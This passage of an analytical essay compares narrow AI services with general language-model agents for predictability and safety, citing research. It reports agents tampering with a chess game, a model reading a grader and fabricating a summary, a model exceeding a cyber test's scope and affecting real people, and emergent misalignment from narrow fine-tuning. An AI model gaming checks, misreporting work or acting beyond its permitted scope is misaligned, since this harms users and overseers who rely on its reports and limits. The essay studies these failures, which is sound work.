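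Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that with enough data and computing power, one system trained on a whole task from start to finish will do it better than a set of separate services. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Drexler answered that general ability consists of many different tasks, each with its own start and finish, so it is a mistake to imagine training one system on all of them this way. He thinks focused components are easier to train and more reliable in combination. Shah agreed that separate components probably cope better with unfamiliar situations. He expected developers to use them first for the hardest tasks of the day and later replace them with single systems.

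Shah's prediction matters because Drexler's limits depend on the boundaries between services. If developers train two services together until they exchange information in a form that people can't read, nobody can be sure what information either service has.

Ngo also argues that an agent trained in a broad environment would not become bounded just because it is used as a service. Many researchers expect to reach superhuman AI by training agents this way, letting them act fairly freely in simulated worlds. Drexler thinks that broad learning need not produce broad goals, and that developers could extract a compact system with only the skills they need. That may be possible, but it only helps if developers do it. Even a strict time limit on a service does not limit its effects, since a planner can think for an hour, stop, and produce a plan that takes ten years to carry out.

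The alternative to a specialised system is often a general model that somebody else has already paid for. Drexler's argument about cost is weaker because it instead compares the specialised system with a bloated version of the same system. Suppose a specialised contract checker costs $900,000 to build and 0.1 cents per document to run, while a general model costs 1 cent per document. The checker saves 0.9 cents per document, so it pays for itself only after 100 million documents. On cost, a specialised system would suit a huge translation business, and a general model would suit a law firm.

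Developers now routinely make narrow systems by training a finished language model further under one fixed instruction, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. The model's other skills don't disappear just because the job doesn't need them.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

People call a system narrow because it has few skills, because it can take few actions, or because somebody has given it a single job. These often go together in game programs but come apart in systems built on language models:

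| System | Skills | Possible actions | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Go | Legal moves | Play Go |
| Language model that sorts email | Broad | Mark a message "read" or "ignore" | Sort email |
| Language model with a computer | Broad | Almost anything the computer allows | Fix one program |

Limiting a system to a few actions helps most with predicting results, because people can check in advance what the worst one could do. It also makes individual actions easier to guess. Someone guessing at random whether the email program will mark a message "read" or "ignore" will be right half the time.

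A system with few skills is unlikely to find a strategy from a distant field, but it can behave unpredictably. An evolved five-in-a-row program had almost no skills and still crashed its opponents' computers. Giving a system a single job does not by itself limit what it can do, because the job describes only what somebody wants from the system.

A system with a very small action space may still not behave as intended. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models in eight settings where the models could score well by doing something their users would not want. In one, a model sorted a user's email, including a message that recommended a better email assistant. In a comparison version, the message recommended a better assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. If the model told the user to ignore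 the first message more often than the second, the researchers counted the difference as specification gaming. Nobody could detect this from a single email, since "ignore" might be a reasonable answer to either.

In another setting, the researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question and told it which wrong answer the grader would reward. The model could only choose an answer, yet this was one of the three settings with the most specification gaming. The small action space had no obvious effect on how often the models misbehaved, but it limited the damage to one wrong answer at a time.

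### Beating a chess engine without outplaying it

The closest comparison between narrow systems and general agents comes from chess. In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues gave language-model agents access to a computer and told them to beat a chess engine, and some of the agents tampered with the game instead of playing it. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, often did this without encouragement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Malmqvist ran a similar experiment with noughts and crosses the same year.

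A chess engine can have the same goal as the agents, but it can only return a move, so making it a hundred times stronger would not let it tamper with the game. The agents were weaker at chess than the engine but had more ways to reach a winning position.

The experiment also shows where forecasts based on ratings stop working. Language models of that time played chess much worse than a good engine, so the Elo formula would have given them almost no chance of winning. But the formula assumes that both sides play by the rules. For a general agent, forecasters also have to estimate how likely it is to act outside them.

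Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe the chess and noughts-and-crosses experiments as toy settings, so they built a wider range. Every leading model they tested, mostly from 2025, gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. In one setting, a model had to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked at the grading program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of a nonexistent article.

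In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. An increase of 170% would take a rate of 10% to 27%. On average, the increase was about 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones, perhaps because much of the training involved code. The same training that improves general models' reasoning also seems to make them more likely to exploit a badly written goal, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that more skilled general models will be easier to rely on.

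Telling the models not to log invalid sales cut gaming in the sales setting almost to zero, but similar instructions made much less difference in the coding settings. The researchers also point out that real users would not know which exploits to forbid. An instruction works only against behaviour that somebody has foreseen, at least in outline. A limit on actions doesn't need that foresight, because it lists what the system may do and rules out everything else.

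In a more serious case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The task had a clear end and an easily checked result. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. Without that access, the model would have had far fewer ways to affect anyone outside the test.

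### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, often to suit it to one job. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can change a model's behavior on subjects the examples never mention. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

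How often models give misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on 48 that they had fixed in advance. Nadaf's own experiments with a smaller model did not reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the educational version. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

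The examples don't have to be harmful. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a related experiment in which models fine-tuned on outdated bird names began to behave in other ways as if they were living in the 19th century. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted answers did so to a lesser extent.

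These results are evidence against applying Drexler's "reliably absent" to a general model with one job, because the model still has its other skills and narrow training can change how it uses them. They are not evidence against his claim about systems that never had those skills, such as AlphaFold, which could not praise a dictator even if it were trained on bad protein structures.

Researchers can partly predict these side effects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five language models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they also gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed roughly the same line across models and training settings:

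Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line without changing the slope, so these settings reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned about the trained subject.

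The slope depended on which layers of the network the training could alter. For unsafe medical advice spreading to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when training altered only the first three layers and 0.37 when it altered only the last three. If α were −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would give unsafe home repair advice about 42% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second.

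The researchers tested the line's predictions by fitting it to four of the models and predicting the fifth. It typically explained about 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in sycophancy (excessive flattery), which spread to other subjects almost completely. Some predictions were poor. When the models learned to give unsafe advice on extreme sports, the slope for unsafe medical advice was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. The forecast also requires first measuring the model on the subject it was trained on, and it predicts only the rate of bad answers, not any particular answer.

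Zhao and colleagues found that the instruction a model receives during training also affects how far a behaviour spreads. They made 120 fine-tuned models from two base models, using four behaviours and 15 standing instructions. One behaviour was to mention goblins in every answer. Models that learned it under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under many other instructions, while some that learned it under an unusual persona did so mainly under that persona. Behaviours usually spread less when the training persona was further from the model's normal one, as measured from the network's activity before training. The correlation was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other, so distance explains roughly a third to a half of the differences in spread.

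Another of their experiments shows how weak a standing instruction can be as a limit. They trained a small model to accept harmful requests and tested it with instructions to refuse them or accept them:

| Instruction during the test | Original model accepts | Trained model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse harmful requests | 0% | 26.2% |
| Accept harmful requests | 76.1% | 100% |

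The instruction to refuse stopped most harmful answers from the trained model, but more than a quarter got through. A company that uses such an instruction to keep a general model to its job is therefore relying on a tendency that further training can change.

There may be ways to contain the effects. Zhao and colleagues penalised a model for departing from its normal behaviour while it learned a new task. In reinforcement learning, this cut one kind of specification gaming from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept the improvement in accuracy. Nadaf removed a pattern of network activity during fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the intended narrow behaviour. Both results come from models much smaller than the leading ones.

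### Forecasting whether a general model will succeed

Ratings work well for chess programs because every game is the same kind of contest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to find a similar measure for general models. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In Elo terms, a task at that horizon is like an opponent of equal strength, so its result is the hardest to forecast.

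The measure gives useful forecasts only if the horizon is known fairly precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the odds of success halve each time a task gets twice as long, a 12-hour task has a 50% chance of success if the estimate is right, 31% if the true horizon is 5.3 hours, and 85% if it is 66 hours. That range is too wide for an airline or a hospital to plan much around.

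Cotra, who works at METR, also found it hard to forecast the next models. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours. In a year it would reach 20 hours if it doubled every six months, or 40 if it doubled every four. Cotra's central forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of staying under about 40. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative.

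Task length is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

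Forecasts of the trend are more reliable than forecasts for one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and found that the estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the people who set the times were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals usually differ, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

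According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It found that models did worse at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone who predicted performance on these two tasks from the models' coding record would have been too optimistic.

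A five-hour task may be long because it is tedious or because it requires good judgment, and a single number for time does not distinguish the two. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes rating each test question on many separate kinds of demand and using those ratings to predict whether a particular model will answer correctly. This should help when a model is strong in one ability and weak in another, but it cannot account for demands that nobody thought to rate. For a general agent, those could include the temptation to win by unintended means.

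### When weakness is the reason for confidence

Some forecasts about general models depend on what the models cannot do. For example, someone might judge that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, is safe for now because it is not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

A club player can safely predict that a beginner will not beat Kasparov without knowing any of the moves in the game. Forecasts like this are often very good, but they become less reliable as the beginner improves, while a forecast that Deep Blue will win becomes more reliable as Deep Blue improves.

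Drexler's argument also relies on missing skills, but the skills are missing for a different reason. His services lack skills that they were never trained to have and that their developers have a reason to leave out, whereas a general model lacks skills because it is not good enough yet, and its developers are trying to improve it. If a model's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so a judgment that depends on limited ability may need revising with every new model. Cotra's experience suggests that people may be late to notice when a judgment is out of date.

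### Could general models be easier to predict?

General models might be more predictable than narrow superhuman systems, at least step by step, because language models learn first from text that people wrote, while programs like KataGo learn mainly by playing against themselves. The network trained to imitate human players gave Move 37 a very low probability, but the move is an ordinary candidate for KataGo, which shows how far self-play can take a program from human habits. A language model fixing a program will often read the error message, find the relevant file, change a line and run the tests, as a programmer would.

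Even the failures tend to be recognisably human. The misaligned models praised dictators or sounded like people from the 19th century. Nadaf found that the pattern of activity behind the broad misalignment was already in the model before the harmful fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with versions that had been trained on text but not yet trained as assistants. Across large sets of questions, the harmlessness of the two versions' answers had a correlation of about 0.3, which is a real connection but explains only about 9% of the differences between questions.

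Reinforcement learning may weaken general agents' advantage in predictability. In coding and mathematics, it rewards any solution that passes the check, much as self-play rewards any strategy that wins, so a model may find solutions that people would not have tried. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture was surprising in this way, though mathematicians soon began using its ideas.

Researchers could adapt the move-match experiments to general agents. They could pause an agent at random points in its work, ask experts to name its next step, and compare the match rate with rates for chess programs. Unlike with chess moves, they would have to decide when two steps count as the same, since two different commands can have the same effect. They would also need to examine the steps that experts failed to predict, since one of those could do more damage than any chess move.
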